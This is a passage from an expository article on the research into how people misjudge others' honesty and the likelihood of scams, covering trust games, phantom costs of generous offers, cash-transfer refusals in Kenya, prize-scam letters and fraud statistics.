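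Experience of managing others does not seem to help people estimate how often others lie. *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 285 professional managers expected 55% of people to lie in the die-guessing task, about 25 points above the actual rate. The managers also thought that insurance fraud, shoplifting and theft at work were much more common than people would admit in anonymous surveys. They may well be right about that, since nobody knows the true rates.

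### Underestimating who can be trusted

Another group of experiments uses the trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand money to a stranger who can share the proceeds or keep them. Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning used it in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). According to *The Trust Gap*, an account of the study by the psychologist Jeremy Dean, each of 120 participants watched 56 short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one. A participant could keep €7.50 or hand it over, in which case the pot could grow to €30 and the other person could give her half or keep it all.

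Participants thought that 52% of the people in the videos would share the money, but 80% did. They underestimated trustworthiness even when the researchers paid them for accurate estimates.

The error cost participants money. They could keep €7.50 or trust someone, which brought €15 if that person shared and nothing otherwise, so a person who maximises expected value should trust whenever the chance of sharing is above 50%. Trusting is worth €12 on average at the actual rate of 80%, but €7.80 at the estimated rate of 52%, only slightly more than the €7.50 a participant could keep. Someone who believed the lower figure and disliked risk even mildly would refuse.

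### Why misplaced distrust persists

Fetchenhauer and Dunning suspected that people stay cynical because they find out, usually painfully, when they have trusted a cheat, but not when they have refused to trust someone honest, since that person never gets a chance to prove their honesty.

To test this, the researchers varied what participants learned after each decision:

- No feedback: participants never learned what the other person had done.
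- One-sided feedback: they learned it only when they had chosen to trust, as usually happens outside the laboratory.
- Full feedback: they learned it every time, even after refusing.

Participants with full feedback were less cynical than those in the other two groups. They raised their estimate to 71% and trusted about 70% of the time.

A small example shows how one-sided feedback can keep an estimate too low. Suppose 80% of strangers are honest, and a person trusts a stranger whenever she thinks the chance that he is honest is at least 50%. She starts out unsure, as if she had met one honest stranger and one dishonest one.

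1. She trusts a stranger, who cheats her. She has now counted one honest stranger out of three, so her estimate falls to 33%.
2. Because 33% is below 50%, she stops trusting strangers.
3. Eight of the next ten strangers would have been honest. She never finds out, so her estimate stays at 33%.

If she had seen what all ten would have done, she would have counted nine honest strangers out of 13, and her estimate would have risen to 69%.

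Under this rule, a person stops trusting for good as soon as the cheats she has met outnumber the honest strangers. The chance that this ever happens is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The other 75% of people keep trusting, and their estimates approach the true 80%. The average estimate settles at about 69%, whereas full feedback would bring everyone to 80%. The mistakes do not cancel out, because a person who is too optimistic keeps meeting strangers and getting evidence that corrects her.

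The experiment shows that full feedback reduces cynicism. It is weaker evidence that one-sided feedback causes cynicism, because participants who got no feedback were cynical too and must have arrived with low expectations. Participants who got full feedback still gave an estimate nine points below the true figure, although *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, Psychologie Aktuell's summary of a later conference paper by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, describes the underestimate as disappearing.

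That summary also includes a rival explanation, error management theory. If trusting a cheat does more harm than missing an honest partner, people may have a built-in tendency to overestimate the chance of being cheated. But a person can allow for the loss from being cheated without distorting her beliefs. The break-even formula already includes that loss, so if she also inflates the probability, she counts it twice. The improvement with full feedback suggests that any such tendency is not fixed.

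People who trust more may also become better at judging whom to trust. Carter and Weber (2010) report the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's argument that trusting people take more risks with others, see more of how honest and dishonest people behave, and learn to tell them apart.

One-sided feedback can make people who refuse every offer too suspicious of fraud, but it can also make people who accept many offers too trusting. Someone who has been lucky so far, like the online shopper in the earlier example, may underestimate the risk. Some victims, such as a donor to a fake charity, never discover the fraud, so they lack evidence that they should be more careful.

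### Wrong ideas about what makes people cheat

People also misjudge when others will be dishonest. In a 2019 study, Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in supposedly lost wallets at public and private institutions around the world and recorded whether anyone contacted the owner. People were more likely to contact the owner when the wallet contained more money, although most people would expect more money to be a greater temptation.

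According to Martuza, the public overestimated the share of wallets that people would return when the wallets held no money or a small sum, but underestimated it when they held a larger sum. Economists overestimated it both for empty wallets and for those with some money. For most wallets people expected too much honesty, so the results do not show general cynicism. The public's clearest mistake was to expect honesty to fall as the amount of money rose.

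The comparison is looser than in the die-guessing experiments because the people making predictions had not faced the same choice themselves. But *Does resource scarcity increase self-serving dishonesty?* reports a similar mistake about what drives dishonesty. In its three experiments, with 4,193 participants in total, neither an actual shortage of resources nor thoughts of scarcity made people cheat more. People in poorer countries were no more inclined to cheat than people in richer ones. Most people wrongly expected scarcity to increase cheating.

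Such mistakes matter for scams because a person who knows how common fraud is overall can still misjudge a particular offer if she is wrong about which features go with fraud. But the wallet result does not show that generous offers are safe, because a fraudster chooses what to promise, while the people who found the wallets did not choose how much money was inside.

### Trading Envelopes

In *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026) used a game that is closer to a scam, because one player profits by persuading another to accept something worthless. In the game, Trading Envelopes, half of 200 envelopes contained $5 and half were empty. The researchers gave each envelope to a sender, who earned $3 if the receiver opened it. A sender with an empty envelope could label it truthfully or claim it contained $5. Full envelopes always carried the true label.

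The receiver could open the envelope and keep whatever was inside, or sell it unopened. She named the lowest price she would accept, and the computer then drew a random offer between $0 and $5. She sold the envelope if the offer was at least her price, and opened it otherwise. This procedure gives her a reason to name what the envelope is worth to her.

Fifty-seven percent of the senders with an empty envelope lied. Knapp and Stelzeneder later asked 365 receivers to estimate this share, offering $1 for an answer within three percentage points. The average estimate was 55.7% and the median was 57%, so there was no sign that receivers overestimated the lying.

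However, the researchers had told about half the receivers the true figure earlier in the experiment. If everyone in that half repeated it, the others must have averaged about 54.5%, slightly below the truth. If some of the informed receivers forgot it and gave lower answers, the others must have averaged more than that. We therefore can't tell from the published average exactly what uninformed receivers believed.

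The prices avoid part of this problem. Each receiver also priced a lottery ticket with the same chance of paying $5 as an envelope labeled "$5". On average, receivers wanted $3.16 for the envelope and $3.13 for the ticket, which had an expected value of about $3.20. As a group, they did not value the envelope less because a person might have lied about it. But among receivers who got no extra help, each person's two prices differed by $0.77 on average, and telling people the true share of liars did not reliably reduce this difference.

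In the game, the share of senders who lie can also differ from the probability that a message is false. Suppose there are 100 full envelopes and 100 empty ones, and 57 of the empty ones carry a false label. Then 157 envelopes are labeled as containing $5, and 57 of them are empty. The probability that such an envelope is empty is therefore 57/157, or 36%, although 57% of senders lied when they had the chance. A receiver who knew the exact rate of lying but mistook it for the chance of an empty envelope would greatly overestimate that chance.

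### Cynicism, or a guess near the middle

Trading Envelopes seems to conflict with the other experiments, but the average estimates are actually much alike:

| Experiment | Average estimate of the dishonest share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game with videos | 48% | 20% |
| Die-guessing task, online participants | 49% | 25% |
| Die-guessing task, managers | 55% | 30% |
| Trading Envelopes | 56% | 57% |

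The actual share of dishonest people ranges from 20% to 57%, but the average estimate ranges only from 48% to 56%. This may be because people expect the worst of others, as the word "cynicism" implies, or because they have little idea how common dishonesty is and give answers near the middle of the scale. People who guess near the middle will overestimate dishonesty when it is rare and underestimate it when it is common.

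The evidence does not show which is right. Paying people for accurate answers would not help those who do not know, and full feedback would correct either kind of error. The four experiments also differ in many ways besides the actual rate of dishonesty, and half of the envelope receivers had seen the answer.

The two explanations make opposite predictions about some scams. If nine in ten messages of a certain kind are fraudulent, people who generally expect the worst should estimate more than 90%, while people who guess near the middle should estimate far too little. A study that measured beliefs about both common and rare kinds of fraud could distinguish the two explanations. The experiments above mostly involve cheating by a minority, so both explanations predict an overestimate.

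### Trusting more than one's beliefs justify

People's choices are often less cynical than their stated beliefs. In a 2009 study, Fetchenhauer and Dunning compared how often people trusted strangers with how trustworthy they thought strangers were and how much risk they accepted in ordinary gambles. Participants greatly underestimated how many strangers would return their money, so they passed up profitable chances to trust. But many still handed over money, even though their low estimates and attitude to risk implied that few would.

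The payoffs in a later experiment show why this is puzzling. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning let participants keep $5 or give it to a stranger who might return $10. Someone who puts the chance of a return at 46% expects $4.60 from trusting, so she should keep the $5 if she wants to maximise expected value.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning argue that people feel obliged to treat a stranger as trustworthy, whatever they privately expect, because refusing would imply that the stranger looks dishonest. Someone might likewise stay on the phone with a caller they think is probably lying, because hanging up feels rude.

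By contrast, Fetchenhauer and Dunning report that participants in an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) were more cautious about trusting a person than about entering a lottery. The participants would accept a lottery with at least a 37% chance of winning, but wanted a 54% chance that a partner was trustworthy. A later study only partly replicated this difference, and the experiment used the disputed threshold method described earlier. Because that method doesn't require participants to refuse a particular person, they may also have felt less obliged to trust.

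People may also be less cynical than they say. Molnar and Heintz compared the beliefs implied by people's choices with their direct estimates of what others would do, and found systematic differences. When asked directly, people significantly overestimated how selfish others were. Stated probabilities are still better evidence of belief than refusals are, but if people exaggerate when asked, the 13.6-point overestimate may be larger than the error that affects their decisions.

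### From dishonest people to fraudulent offers

None of these studies asked people how likely a real-world offer was to be a scam and then compared their answers with the actual share of scams among such offers. They therefore give only indirect support to the claim that people overestimate the probability of a scam.

The experiments suggest that people often overestimate how likely an ordinary stranger is to cheat when given an unexpected chance. Someone advertising a used bicycle may be such a stranger, but an unsolicited investment offer may come from someone who cheats for a living and has practised the message on thousands of others.

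The amount at stake probably matters too. When a pilot of Trading Envelopes paid senders $5 instead of $3, the share who lied was 73% rather than 57%, although the difference was not statistically significant. A professional fraudster can gain far more than $5 from one victim.

The number of offers each person sends matters even more. Suppose that 999 honest people each send one genuine offer and a single fraudster sends 10,000 fake ones. Only 0.1% of senders are dishonest, but 91% of the offers are scams. Someone who thought 10% of people were fraudsters would overestimate their number a hundredfold, but if she then assumed that 10% of the offers were scams, she would greatly underestimate her risk.

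In one of the experiments in *Beliefs versus Reality*, Martuza and his colleagues gave some of 981 adults accurate information about how honest participants had been. According to Dolan, this included that about 70% of people are honest in such tests. Those who read the information reported more trust in people generally. They may be right to trust neighbours and colleagues more, but the information is almost no help in judging who sent an unexpected email.

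## Why a more generous offer can be refused more often

The size of an offer is evidence about whether it is genuine. Few people would pay a stranger far more than the going rate, but a fraudster can promise any sum because he doesn't intend to pay it. Under the break-even rule, a person should accept when the scam probability s is below G/(G + L). Raising the gain G raises this threshold, but it can also make a scam seem more likely, which raises s. In several experiments, people became less willing to accept an offer when it offered more money.

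### Refusing a paid cookie

Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray (2024), in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, report ten preregistered experiments with 4,205 participants in the United States and Iran. In the first experiment, a student with a box of cookies approached 200 people sitting alone on a university campus and said he had some left over. He offered some of them a cookie and offered to pay the others $2 to eat one. He then left and secretly watched whether they ate it.

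When the cookie was free, 41.4% of people took one and 39.4% ate it. When it came with $2, only 22.9% took one and 20.5% ate it. Many people, especially those who had refused, said afterwards that they thought something was wrong with the cookies.

This was the only one of the ten experiments that observed real choices, and those remarks were its only evidence of what people believed. The result is also imprecise. After the researchers excluded 18 people, 182 remained, and the true fall in cookie-eating could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 32 percentage points. They had planned for 100 people and later added another 100, which makes a false positive more likely if they had already looked at the results. The wording of the offers also differed. In the free version, the student asked people whether they would like a cookie, but in the paid version the student offered them money to eat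 one, which may sound strange whatever the amount.

Vonasch and his colleagues call the suspected problem a phantom cost, meaning a hidden drawback that people infer when an offer is generous for no stated reason. Despite the name, the drawback may be real. According to their theory, people expect others to act in their own interest in a transaction. When someone appears not to, people look for an explanation, and if they find no innocent one, they assume there is a catch.

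### Imagined rides, wages and flights

In the other nine experiments, participants read about a hypothetical offer, said whether they would accept it, and rated or described their suspicions. Four of these experiments compared an ordinary offer or request with one that included money. The table gives participants' average willingness on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Imagined situation | Without payment | With payment |
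|---|---|---|
| Eating a stranger's spare ice cream ($100) | 0.35 | −0.79 |
| Letting a stranger into an apartment building ($100) | −0.41 | −2.16 |
| Taking a ride home with a fellow air passenger ($100) | −0.58 | −1.69 |
| Walking down a path that a stranger recommends ($20) | 1.56 | −0.56 |

Suspicion rose in all four experiments. In the ice cream experiment, 46% of participants mentioned a risk when explaining their answer to the free offer, compared with 71% when the offer came with $100. This increase counts against the overjustification effect, a rival explanation in which paying people to do something enjoyable makes them enjoy it less. Losing interest in ice cream would not give people a reason to mention poison.

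In one experiment, participants imagined being construction workers who normally earned $15 an hour, and considered a job paying between $5 and $960 an hour. Their willingness to take it rose until the wage reached about $35 and then fell. On a scale from −10 to +10, it averaged 4.09 at $15 and 0.58 at $960, so even at the highest wage people on average leaned slightly towards taking the job.

The pattern was similar for 505 Iranians who imagined being cleaners. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness was 5.01 at the normal wage, 5.67 at double the wage and 4.50 at 20 times the wage.

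Participants' suspicions about these jobs covered more than the chance of a scam. The questions asked whether the job would be hard or dangerous, as well as whether it had a hidden downside. A job that pays $960 an hour might be genuine but in a war zone, as some participants suggested. Someone who expects this values the job less, but may not think anyone is lying about the pay.

People also differ in how readily they become suspicious. When the construction wage was $22 instead of $15, participants who generally distrusted others saw significantly more hidden costs, while trusting participants did not.

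### Giving a reason

Giving a reason for the generosity made people less suspicious. In one version of the path experiment, the woman who offered $20 explained that she was on a game show and would win if people took the path. Her explanation raised average willingness from −0.56 to 0.70, reversing about 60% of the drop the payment had caused.

In another experiment, participants had to choose between three flights in Indonesia on unfamiliar airlines. Two cost $235 and $275. When the third cost $205, people's willingness to take it averaged 5.26 on a scale from −10 to +10, but when it cost $15, the average was −1.07. The average was 1.44 among participants who also learned from a guidebook that the $15 flight was cheap because its seats were small and uncomfortable. Knowing about the seats made people more willing to take the flight because they otherwise imagined worse reasons for the low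 price, such as frequent crashes.

The explanations reduced the effect in both experiments but did not remove it. These experiments are also the best evidence that suspicion causes the refusals. In the other experiments, more suspicious participants were less willing to accept, but someone who has decided to refuse may come up with a suspicion afterwards to justify it. In these two, the researchers randomly chose who received an explanation, and those who did were less suspicious and more willing to accept.

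Not every refusal of a generous offer involves suspicion. In Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem ‘Too Good to Be True’*, the psychologist Rachel McCloy suggests that people may also worry about being in the giver's debt. Young (2024) cautions in *Overly good deals put us off* that most of the experiments asked people what they would do, sometimes in extreme situations.

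The experiments also can't show whether people are too suspicious. The cookies on the campus were harmless, so refusing one out of fear was a false alarm. But to know whether that fear was excessive, we would need the base rate of bad intentions among strangers who pay people to eat something, which Vonasch and his colleagues did not measure.

### Inferring a probability from a payoff

People may also be wary of large promises because large payoffs are usually unlikely. Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, examined this relationship in several kinds of real gamble. The clearest is roulette. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, and a $1 bet on n of them returns 36/n dollars if it wins, including the original dollar. The chance of winning is n/38. A bet on one number therefore returns $36 with a probability of 1/38, while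 a bet on 18 numbers returns $2 with a probability of 18/38. The average return is always

(n/38) × (36/n) = 36/38,

or about 95 cents. A player who knew only the payout could work out the probability from it.

Pleskac and Hertwig found a similar relationship in 34,443 bets on British horse races and in the pricing of life insurance. They found a looser one in a catalogue of bull semen for dairy farmers, where bulls whose daughters promised more profit tended to have lower conception rates. Pleskac and Hertwig propose that people use this relationship to estimate a probability when they know only the payoff, and call this the risk–reward heuristic. In their experiments, people judged larger prizes to be less likely, and these judgements influenced what they chose.

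According to *A new test of the risk-reward heuristic*, the trade-off between risk and reward is often close to a fair bet, meaning one with an expected value of zero. Someone who assumes that a stranger's offer is a fair bet therefore infers the scam probability at which the offer breaks even. If she could gain $2,000 or lose $500, she infers an 80% chance of a scam. If the promised gain rises to $20,000, she infers a 97.6% chance, so the expected value is still zero.

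The heuristic can therefore explain why a more generous offer might not be more attractive. It can explain why people like the larger offer less only if s rises faster than it would in a fair bet or people dislike risk. The effect of uncomfortable seats on demand for a $15 flight also suggests that people consider why an offer is generous, as well as how large it is.

People can hesitate over unusually good odds even when they know the probabilities. In the two experiments of *Too good to be true?* (2019), 183 participants put prices on gambles. Some participants first saw many gambles in which high payoffs came with low probabilities. This group then took longer over gambles that broke the pattern, especially the unusually valuable ones, which also made their pupils widen. The study recorded prices, response times and pupil size, which do not show whether participants suspected deceit.

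### How fast suspicion has to rise

A larger promise justifies a refusal only if it makes the person suspicious enough to outweigh the extra money. This is easiest to see with odds. The odds of a scam are s/(1 − s), so a scam probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The break-even rule then becomes:

accept if s/(1 − s) < G/L.

If the gain grows tenfold and the loss stays the same, the odds of a scam that a person can tolerate also grow tenfold. Someone who maximises expected value and would accept the smaller offer should therefore refuse the larger one only if she judges the odds of a scam to be at least ten times higher.

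Suppose a stranger offers a short job but asks for a $500 deposit. The worker loses the deposit if the job is a scam and gains G if it is genuine.

| Gain if genuine | Judged scam probability | Break-even scam probability | Expected value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 20% | 28.6% | $60 |
| $2,000 | 60% | 80% | $500 |
| $2,000 | 90% | 80% | −$250 |

If the larger sum raises her scam probability from 20% to 60%, the odds of a scam rise only sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2. She should still accept, and the offer is worth more to her than before. If the probability rises to 90% instead, the odds are 9:1, which is 36 times the original odds, and she should refuse.

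Which reaction is correct depends on how many offers of each size are genuine. If 200 out of 1,000 offers of $200 are scams, the probability of a scam is 20%. If 18 out of 20 offers of $2,000 are scams, the probability is 90%. If only 12 of those 20 are scams, it is 60%, and a person who refuses because the offer looks too good to be true gives up an average of $500.

When the possible loss is large, a small increase in suspicion can be enough to make someone refuse a more generous offer. Suppose a free cookie is worth $1 to a student and being poisoned would be as bad as losing $200. She should take it if she thinks the chance of poison is below 1/201, or 0.5%. If she is also offered $2 to eat it, the limit rises to 3/203, or 1.5%. But if the payment raises her estimate from 0.3% to 2%, she should accept the free cookie and refuse the paid one, even though she is still 98% sure it is safe.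 The sharp fall in acceptance on the campus therefore doesn't mean that people thought the cookies were probably poisoned.

### Free money in western Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly gives cash to poor households without conditions. Its *Refusals in Kenya* (2016) reports that roughly 45% of the households the charity approached in and around Homa Bay, a county in western Kenya, declined to take part. The offer was worth about a year's salary. In Siaya, another county in the region, more than 95% of eligible recipients had accepted.

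GiveDirectly attributed the refusals to disbelief that a new organisation would give away so much money and ask for nothing in return. Rumours spread that the cash came from cults or devil worshippers. The refusals were real choices about a large sum, but GiveDirectly reports no measurements of what people believed. Because the transfers were genuine, a household that refused for fear of a trick lost a large sum to a false alarm.

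In *The gift of free money*, the anthropologist Mario Schmidt (2022) argues instead that people could not easily tell what kind of exchange the money was part of, because they did not know who was giving it or what the giver wanted. He carried out fifteen long interviews with recipients, people who had refused, people who were not eligible, and former field officers. The interviews took place around Kaleko, a market town in Homa Bay County where he had done research for ten years.

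One man who had refused the transfer said his father and his church had taught him not to take anything for free. He also refused about $5 that Schmidt offered to thank him for the interview, although it was more than a day's pay for casual work. He laughed and said that he, as the host, should have been the one to give something. A fear of fraud would not easily explain this.

Other people called the transfer "blood money". They thought it was the first half of a bargain and that the givers would later demand the life of a family member. According to Schmidt, these people thought the money came with conditions that were still secret. This is very close to a phantom cost. Someone who took the rumour seriously needed only a tiny probability to justify refusing. If she thought losing a child would be 10,000 times as bad as going without the money, she should have refused unless she put the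 chance below about 0.01%.

Rumours could also serve someone's interests. Schmidt reports that a local politician who had tried and failed to gain control of the money spread some of them.

The two explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions. Evidence that the offer is genuine should change people's minds if they refuse because they do not believe it, but may make no difference if they refuse because they do not want to be tied to an unknown giver.

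GiveDirectly tried to reduce refusals by sending out mobilisers, going on the radio and using testimonials from past recipients. In parts of one area, refusals fell from 80% to 20% within two months, but in another area they stayed at around 40% for weeks. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the fall these efforts caused.

The experience in Siaya suggests that even a false explanation for the money can make people more willing to accept it. Schmidt describes a rumour that Barack Obama, whose father came from the county, had arranged the transfers with the Kenyan politician Raila Odinga. Several field officers told him that such stories had helped people accept the programme. The rumour gave people a reason for the generosity, as the phantom-cost theory requires. It also connected the money to someone they considered their own, which supports Schmidt's account.

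GiveDirectly did not test different amounts there, so these refusals do not show that fewer people would have refused a smaller transfer. Charities that worked on HIV, water and farming also met resistance in the area, so some of the distrust probably had little to do with the size of the offer.

### Fear of being cheated and the stock market

The fear of being cheated may also keep people out of legitimate investments. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales made this argument in *Trusting the Stock Market* (2008). In their model, an investor buys shares only if they still look better than a safe investment after she allows for how likely she thinks she is to lose her money to fraud.

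Suppose that shares return 8% a year on average and a savings account returns 3%. If fraud would cost her everything and she is neutral about risk, she should buy shares when

(1 − s) × 1.08 > 1.03,

which means that s must be below 4.6%. A fund that promised 20% would be worth buying up to a scam probability of 14.2%, but the promise itself might make her more suspicious than that.

The model could help explain why some wealthy people own no shares. The time it takes to learn about investing matters less to people with more money to invest, but the chance of fraud applies to every dollar they invest.

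Guiso and his colleagues found in Dutch and Italian survey data that less trusting people were less likely to own shares. This links a belief to a real choice, but people reported how trustworthy they thought others were and did not estimate the probability of fraud, so the data can't show whether they overestimated that risk. The link is also only a correlation, and trusting people may differ from others in ways the researchers could not fully account for.

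### When a robot makes the offer

If people suspect generous offers because they expect others to be selfish, they should be less suspicious of a machine that seems to have no interests. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, tested this with 855 Americans, who imagined buying a used car with a market value of $30,000. A salesman or a sales robot offered it for either $29,900 or, without explanation, $5,000. The study measured participants' suspicions and whether they said they would buy the car.

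The lower price made participants more suspicious of the car, the seller and the dealership's manager. On a seven-point scale, suspicion of the car rose by about 1.5 points when the seller was human and 0.9 when it was a robot. Participants also considered the robot much less self-interested than the salesman.

But more people said they would buy the car at the lower price. The odds of buying at $5,000 were 2.8 times the odds at $29,900 when the seller was human, and 7.5 times when it was a robot. The break-even rule may explain this. At $29,900, the buyer gains $100 if the car is sound and loses $29,900 if it is worthless, so her break-even probability is 0.3%. At $5,000, she gains $25,000 or loses $5,000, so it is 83%. The discount makes the gain larger and the loss smaller. By contrast, adding $2 to a cookie doesn't reduce the harm from eating a bad one, and a cheaper air ticket doesn't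 make a crash less serious.

The researchers also described some sellers as free to set their own prices and others as closely supervised. Participants were more suspicious of the independent sellers' motives but were no less likely to buy from them.

A smaller incentive did backfire in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026). The 664 participants imagined looking for a parking space in an unfamiliar area, where a person or one of five robots pointed out a free one. In half of the versions, the person or robot also offered them $10 to park there. The study again measured suspicion and a hypothetical choice.

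The $10 reduced acceptance by about 17 percentage points. In the researchers' statistical model, it lowered acceptance by 28 points by making participants more suspicious, but otherwise raised it by 11. Participants were most suspicious of the human, then of a robot built to look almost exactly like him, and least suspicious of the four more mechanical robots. However, the increase in suspicion caused by the $10 did not differ significantly among the six.

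The evidence is less clear on whether payment backfires when a robot makes the offer in person. Lebrun and his colleagues had earlier repeated the cookie experiment with a human and a small humanoid robot, but they describe the result inconsistently in their 2025 paper. They write in one place that adding money made people less likely to accept from either the human or the robot, and in another that the experiment did not reproduce this effect.

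Some participants in the parking experiment thought a person was secretly controlling the robot. The more they suspected the robot, the more they suspected that person, by almost exactly the same amount. Even if people think a machine has no interests of its own, they may still wonder who is behind its offer.

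## When people accept scams, and when suspicion pays

People who turn down free money may be too suspicious, but many others send money to strangers who promise them a prize. Their behavior would need explaining if people generally overestimated the probability of a scam. Some who respond underestimate that probability. Others suspect a scam and respond anyway, which can make sense if the prize is large enough compared with the stake.

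### Prize letters

Prize scammers write to thousands of people, tell each one they have won, and ask for a fee or personal details. Wood (2018), in *Why are there so many suckers?*, describes two experiments in which she, Yaniv Hanoch and other researchers tested how people react to such letters. They studied 25 letters that had worked on real victims, supplied by the postal inspector's office in Los Angeles, and wrote a one-page letter in the same style. It called the reader "already a winner" and gave an "activation number" to contact. Some versions claimed that a well-known shop had provided the reader's name, and some set a deadline.

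Of the 211 people in the first experiment, 48% were at least somewhat willing to contact the number, whichever version they read. In the second experiment, with 291 people, the researchers added an activation fee of $5 to $100 to some of the letters. About 25% were still willing to respond, including more than a fifth of those asked to pay $100. About 60% thought the letter was probably a scam, but many still saw a possible benefit.

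Almost all unsolicited letters of this kind are fraudulent, so the other 40% or so of participants were too trusting. A general tendency to overestimate the probability of a scam would not produce this result. It fits better with the earlier suggestion that people guess near the middle of the scale. But the 60% is a share of participants, not an average probability, so it doesn't show how far off their estimates were. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, and someone who says she might call may never do so.

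### A scam as a lottery ticket

Wood suggests that these scams may act as "unofficial lotteries", with a low cost of entry and a high chance of failure. The break-even rule shows how well this could explain why someone who suspects a scam might still respond. The University of Plymouth's press release about the same experiments, *Mass marketing scams*, gives $25,000 as an example prize. If the prize is genuine, the winner gains $25,000 minus the fee.

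| Fee | Total loss if a scam | Break-even scam probability |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 99.98% |
| $100 | $100 | 99.6% |
| $100 | $10,000 | 71% |

Someone who is 99% sure that the letter is a scam should therefore still pay $100 if she maximises expected value and can't lose more than that. Her average gain is 0.01 × $24,900 − 0.99 × $100 = $150. Thinking that the letter is probably a scam is far too weak a reason for her to throw it away.

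She may be overestimating the chance that the prize is genuine. If only one such letter in 100,000 is genuine, her estimate of 1% is too high by just under one percentage point, but it is 1,000 times the true probability. At the true probability, paying loses her almost the whole $100 on average. People also tend to overweight small probabilities, which could make the gamble even more attractive to her.

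The bottom row of the table shows a different mistake. A lottery player can lose only the price of her ticket, but a person who answers a scam letter identifies herself as a promising target. Wood warns that fraudsters may then pursue her by phone, email and post, and that people overestimate their ability to back out. If answering the letter would eventually cost her $10,000, she should ignore it if she thinks the chance of a scam is above 71%.

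The effect of the fee is hard to reconcile with the lottery explanation. A $5 fee barely changes the value of a ticket that might pay $25,000, yet willingness to respond was about half as high in the experiment with fees. According to the University of Plymouth, it made no difference whether the fee was $5 or $10, although high fees put some people off. The request for money may have made the letter look more like a scam. Some people may also have been curious enough to make a phone call but unwilling to pay. The lottery explanation is more plausible for the people who would still have paid.

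### Plain letters attracted the most interest

A later experiment found much less willingness to pay. In *Consumers’ response to mass market scam solicitations*, Klapatch, Hanoch and colleagues (2022) used a computer to sort 215 real scam letters into four types by features such as the size of the prize, the fee, the use of colour and the emotional tone. They showed 281 American adults one typical letter each. Only 13% expressed any interest, and 2% said they were likely to send the fee.

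Plain, businesslike letters with little emotion or urgency interested 22% of their readers, compared with 6% for emotional letters that kept mentioning the prize and its scarcity. No other two types of letter differed significantly in a statistical test. The plain letters also tended to offer the smallest prizes, as one would expect if generous offers arouse suspicion. But the size of the prize may not explain the difference, because the letters differed in many other ways and each type had only one letter.

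Most participants were very wary. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the risk of sending the fee at about 6.7 on average and the benefit at about 1.6. Younger adults saw less risk than older ones and were more interested, contrary to the stereotype of the elderly victim. People who had seen a similar letter before were less interested.

A scam can be profitable even if nearly everyone recognises it. If a letter costs $1 to send and each victim pays $60, the fraudster profits once more than one reader in 60 (1.7%) pays. Scams can therefore have many victims even when most people are suspicious enough, or too suspicious.

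### What victims told researchers

The Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009), a British government report by psychologists at the University of Exeter, combined interviews with victims, an analysis of scam letters, questionnaires and an experiment with a simulated prize scam. Some victims described their decision as a long-odds gamble. They recognised that something was wrong with the offer but tried it anyway because the reward was so large compared with the first payment.

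Some victims had also hidden their decision from family and friends, as if they feared being told it was unwise. This suggests that they were more suspicious than their actions implied. But they were looking back after losing money, and may have exaggerated their earlier doubts to seem less foolish.

Victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam, such as investments or prize draws. They also reported putting more thought into the offer than non-victims did, but non-victims often threw scam letters away almost unread, so only people who were already tempted had much to think about. The difference therefore doesn't mean that careful thought makes people easier to cheat.

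The researchers estimated that 10% to 20% of the population were particularly vulnerable, depending on the measure. People who had responded to a scam before were consistently more likely to show interest in another. A population average can therefore hide a minority who are far too trusting.

People may also underestimate their own chance of falling for a scam, even if they overestimate how common scams are. An article in The Psychologist describes experiments in which participants thought they were less likely than others to fall for phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to steal information or money. In an eye-tracking study with 160 participants, people making predictions about themselves also looked less at information about how often others had been fooled.

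### Losses and numbers of victims

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $12.5 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The figures come from about 3 million reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Many victims never report a fraud, and the agency estimates the true loss in 2024 may have been as high as $195.9 billion.

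HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI also received just over a million complaints about internet crime, with losses of nearly $21 billion. About 453,000 of the complaints concerned online fraud, which accounted for more than $17.7 billion of the losses. These figures can't be added to the FTC's because the two sets of data overlap, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

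Surveys can include victims who never complained to anyone. The UK's Office for National Statistics used a household survey to estimate that England and Wales had about 4.2 million incidents of fraud in the year to March 2025. About 3 million involved a loss, and the victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those cases.

None of these figures measures how likely people thought a scam was. Some fraud, such as the theft of card details, involves no decision by the victim. In 2024, 38% of people who reported a fraud to the FTC had lost money, but the share among everyone who received a fraudulent message must have been far lower, since most people who ignore a scam don't report it.

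According to the House committee cited in FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*, fraudsters targeted nearly 75% of Americans with some type of online scam, and about 15 million people became victims in 2025. In a population of about 340 million, this means roughly 6% of those targeted became victims. Many of those targeted must have received more than one scam. Someone who receives 100 scams a year and has a 99.9% chance of recognising each still has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of falling for at least one.

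### Telling scams apart and calling things scams

A person who falls for few scams may be good at recognising them, or she may just distrust everything. Psychologists separate these possibilities using signal detection theory, a framework for studying decisions based on uncertain evidence. It distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell scams from genuine offers, from response bias, the readiness to call an offer a scam.

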